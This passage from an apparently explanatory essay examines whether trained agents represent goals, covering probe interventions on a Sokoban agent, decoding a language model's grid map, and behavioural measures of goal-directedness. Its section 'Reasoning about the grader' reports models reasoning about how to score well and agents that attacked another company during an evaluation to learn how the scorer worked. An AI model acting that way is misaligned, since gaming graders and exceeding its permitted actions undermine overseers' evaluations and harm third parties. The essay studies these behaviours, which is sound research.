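Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chooses the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added the weights of random, untrained probes,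 scaled to a similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | Same, random probe | Box takes long route | Same, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random probes' success rates varied widely, so the averages in those columns are rough. The trained probes still did much better overall, especially in the third layer. That is good evidence that the agent acts on these plans. A fixed as-if objective such as "solve the level quickly" can't explain why the altered agent takes the long route. The agent's training history can't explain it either, because it is the same before and after the change.

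The interventions changed the agent's route but not its destination, since the boxes still had to end up on targets. They therefore show that the network represents a way to reach the goal, but they don't isolate a representation of the goal itself. The study of the maze-solving network from the previous section comes closer. Eleven channels in the network tracked where the cheese was, and changing them could partly redirect the agent. The agent also went to places other than the cheese, so these channels represented only one of the things that steered it.

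### An objective that would not come out

One researcher tried a more direct way to isolate an objective in small reinforcement-learning agents. The idea was to train an agent on one reward until it knew its environment well, then train it further on a different reward in the same environment. If its knowledge of the environment hardly changed in the second stage, most of the change in its weights should relate to its objective.

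Call the weights after the two stages $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. The researcher subtracted the second stage's change from the first agent, which gives

$$\theta^* = \theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A) = 2\theta_A - \theta_B$$

The researcher hoped this agent would avoid whatever the second reward had encouraged. Since the subtraction would also damage the agent's skills, the researcher briefly retrained it on the first reward. The retrained agent showed no visible tendency to avoid what the second reward had encouraged.

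The method assumed that the agent works out its behaviour from a separate objective each time it acts. If the weights instead store the behaviour directly, as a habit, the second stage changes the habits along with any objective. The method also assumed that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect, which may not be true in a network with nonlinear layers. The failure therefore shows only that this subtraction couldn't extract a represented objective, and the agent may still have had one.

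### Decoding a plan without showing that the model uses it

The internals of language models are even harder to analyze. Arghal and colleagues, whose agent took a detour for a useless key, also looked for representations of the task inside the agent. It was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and it had to cross a grid one step at a time with the whole grid written out in its prompt.

The researchers trained probes to predict what each square contained from the model's activity just before it began to reason. A linear probe got 39 per cent of squares right on 11-by-11 grids, while a small neural network got 76 per cent. On average, the probes placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they located the walls only roughly. After the model had reasoned, overall accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent.

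Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66 per cent of the time using the model's activity from after reasoning and 42 per cent using activity from before, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Using the activity from before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in only 7 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do so about once in a thousand tries, but chance is easy to beat here. Routes often run straight for several squares, so a decoder that just repeated its first guess would also beat it.

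The decoded maps might explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one, so the agent may have been moving sensibly towards a slightly wrong goal location. However, in an open grid about half of all moves bring an agent closer to a randomly placed goal, so some of this agreement would arise even if the decoded map had no influence on the agent.

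Successful decoding shows that the network's activity contains information, but the network may not use it, or may use it only for another purpose. The whole grid was in the prompt, so it would be surprising if none of it could be recovered. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself, which is one reason Bush and colleagues preferred small linear probes.

Arghal and colleagues used patching to test whether the model relies on its representation of the grid. They replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either where the prompt described the grid or just before the model gave its move. Patching at the grid description is close to changing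 the grid in the prompt, and patching just before the move is close to replacing the answer, so neither reveals much about how the model uses the grid to choose a move.

The model may still use its map despite this failure. The information could be spread over many layers and positions, so changing one copy would leave the others to determine what the model does. In Sokoban, by contrast, Bush and colleagues wrote a new plan into the places where they had read the old one, and the agent followed it.

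### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Some researchers measure how goal-directed a network is from its behaviour, because looking inside it is difficult. According to Arghal and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) built on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified if doing so helps predict what the system does. The resulting measure depends on how well a proposed utility function predicts the agent's choices.

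For a single choice between $k$ actions, we can write a measure of this kind as

$$G_U = \max_{\beta}\; E_\pi\!\left[\log_2 p_\beta(a) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{k}\right], \qquad p_\beta(a) \propto e^{\beta U(a)}$$

Here $p_\beta$ is the prediction of an observer who thinks the agent prefers actions with higher utility $U$, and $\beta$ is how reliably the observer expects it to choose them. The score is how much better this prediction is than one that assumes the agent acts at random. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its right. If it always goes right, the score is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If it goes right 80 per cent of the time, the score is 0.28 bits, and if it goes each way equally often, the score is zero.

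The calculation by Langosco and colleagues, described at the beginning, compares all the goals an observer considers plausible with all the fixed rules. The measure here tests only one goal against random behaviour, so a mouse whose only response is "go right" gets the full score for wanting cheese. In the coin game's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would get the same score. We can therefore use the measure to judge how useful an as-if objective is, but not whether the agent represents it.

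Low scores can be misleading as well, since an agent may pursue a goal badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would allow. Suppose a model can place a block correctly 80 per cent of the time. If it always tried its best, it would build a tower of three blocks in about 51 per cent of attempts. A model that succeeded in 50 per cent would be using nearly all its ability, while a rate of 25 per cent would have to be explained by something other than lack of ability. According to Arghal and colleagues, the study found that goal-directedness in this sense differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

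But a model might fall short for several reasons, such as losing track of the task on long problems or preferring something else. A high score is ambiguous too, because a system with a different goal may do its assigned task well when that serves its own goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore want behaviour and internal states to be measured together.

### Reasoning about the grader

Some current models put into plain words what may be a representation of the training process. Researchers have reported models that reason about which answer a likely grader would score best. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the main goal of OpenAI agents that attacked another company during an evaluation seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

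In such cases, the model clearly has some concept of a grader, so it isn't one of the simple agents for which Turner argued that reward need not be the aim. But thinking about a grader doesn't show that the model's goal is a high score. A student may study old exam papers to get a good mark, or to find out what a badly worded question means. A model that can't tell what its task requires has a similar reason to find out how the scorer works.

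Written reasoning also doesn't always control what a model does, as the agent that named the safe and used the drawer shows. In a devaluation test, the experimenter could tell the model that nobody will use the score, or that the grader now prefers a different kind of answer, while leaving the user's request unchanged. If a good score is the goal, the model's behaviour should change. The experimenter could also delete the sentences about the grader from the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. If the model still gave the same answer, those sentences probably didn't cause it.

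### Selection as the cause of representations

A defender of selection explanations can reply that they are compatible with represented goals, because selection explains why the representations exist. In Sokoban training, agents that push boxes before planning earn less reward. Bush and colleagues checked the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its plans had become readable. Richens and Everitt argue more generally that reward across many environments favours agents with causal models, since no agent can adapt to so many changes without one. They add that agents may still fail to learn such a model, because the training data may not contain enough information.

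The reply defends the modest thesis well. Selection supplies the ultimate explanation and the plan the proximate one, so the two are compatible, just as the warbler's winter food supply and the cold air that set it off both explain its migration. The reply doesn't defend the strong thesis, which says that training history and an as-if objective are enough. Somebody who knew only those would expect the Sokoban agent to take the short route, and would be wrong whenever its plan had been altered. Plans can also go wrong in ordinary play, without being altered, and then the agent's own plan is a better guide to its next move than the best solution to the level.

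Selection pressures can also help predict when an agent will represent the outcome of its actions. If a lever always gives food and food is always worth having, habit and foresight earn the same reward, so training does not favour foresight. Suppose instead that there are two levers, one for food and one for water. Before each trial, lights show whether each outcome is worth 1 point or nothing, with equal chances and independently of the other. An agent that always presses the same lever averages 0.5 points, while one that responds to the lights averages 0.75, because at least one outcome is worth a point in three-quarters of trials.

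Even this agent could manage with a few reflexes, such as "press left when the left light is on". But if the trainer keeps changing which of ten levers gives which of ten foods, there are more than 3.6 million possible arrangements. Learning a separate reflex for each would take far more experience than learning to find the lever that gives the food currently worth having. An agent trained on enough of these arrangements to do well on new ones should therefore be much more likely to pass a devaluation test than one trained on a single lever.
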